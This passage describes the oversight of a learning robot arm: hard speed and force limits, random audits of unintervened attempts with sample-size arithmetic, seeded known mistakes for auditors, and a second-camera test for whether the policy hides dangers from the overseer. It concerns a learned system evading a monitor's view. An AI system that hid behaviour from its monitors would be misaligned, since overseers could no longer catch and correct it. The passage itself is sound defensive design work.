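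Hard limits protect the robot even when nobody is paying attention. A controller can cap the arm's speed and force and keep it inside a fixed area, and these limits still apply when the gripper is hidden from the overseer. They suit dangers that develop faster than a person can react. But a limit covers only what its designers can define using quantities the robot measures. For example, a force cap high enough for the robot to insert a plug may also let it bend a pin by pressing the plug in crooked.

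Someone other than the overseer can check for the remaining misses by watching a random sample of attempts that had no intervention, preferably from another camera angle. If 2% of these attempts contain a danger that the overseer missed, a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 12 seconds per attempt, that is 30 minutes of video. If the auditor also misses one danger in five, the sample has to grow to about 190 to keep the same chance of finding one.

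Auditors also get tired, and the mistakes they look for are rare. Mixing in recordings of known mistakes would give auditors more to find and make it possible to give them feedback and measure how many they catch. It may also cause more false alarms, but a second look at the video could settle those.

A team could test for hiding by giving the overseer a second camera view for a few sessions without updating the policy. If interventions rise sharply, the old view hid something, and the new recordings will show what. The extra view may also make the overseer more alert for a while, so the team should check whether the new interventions cluster around movements the first camera couldn't see.
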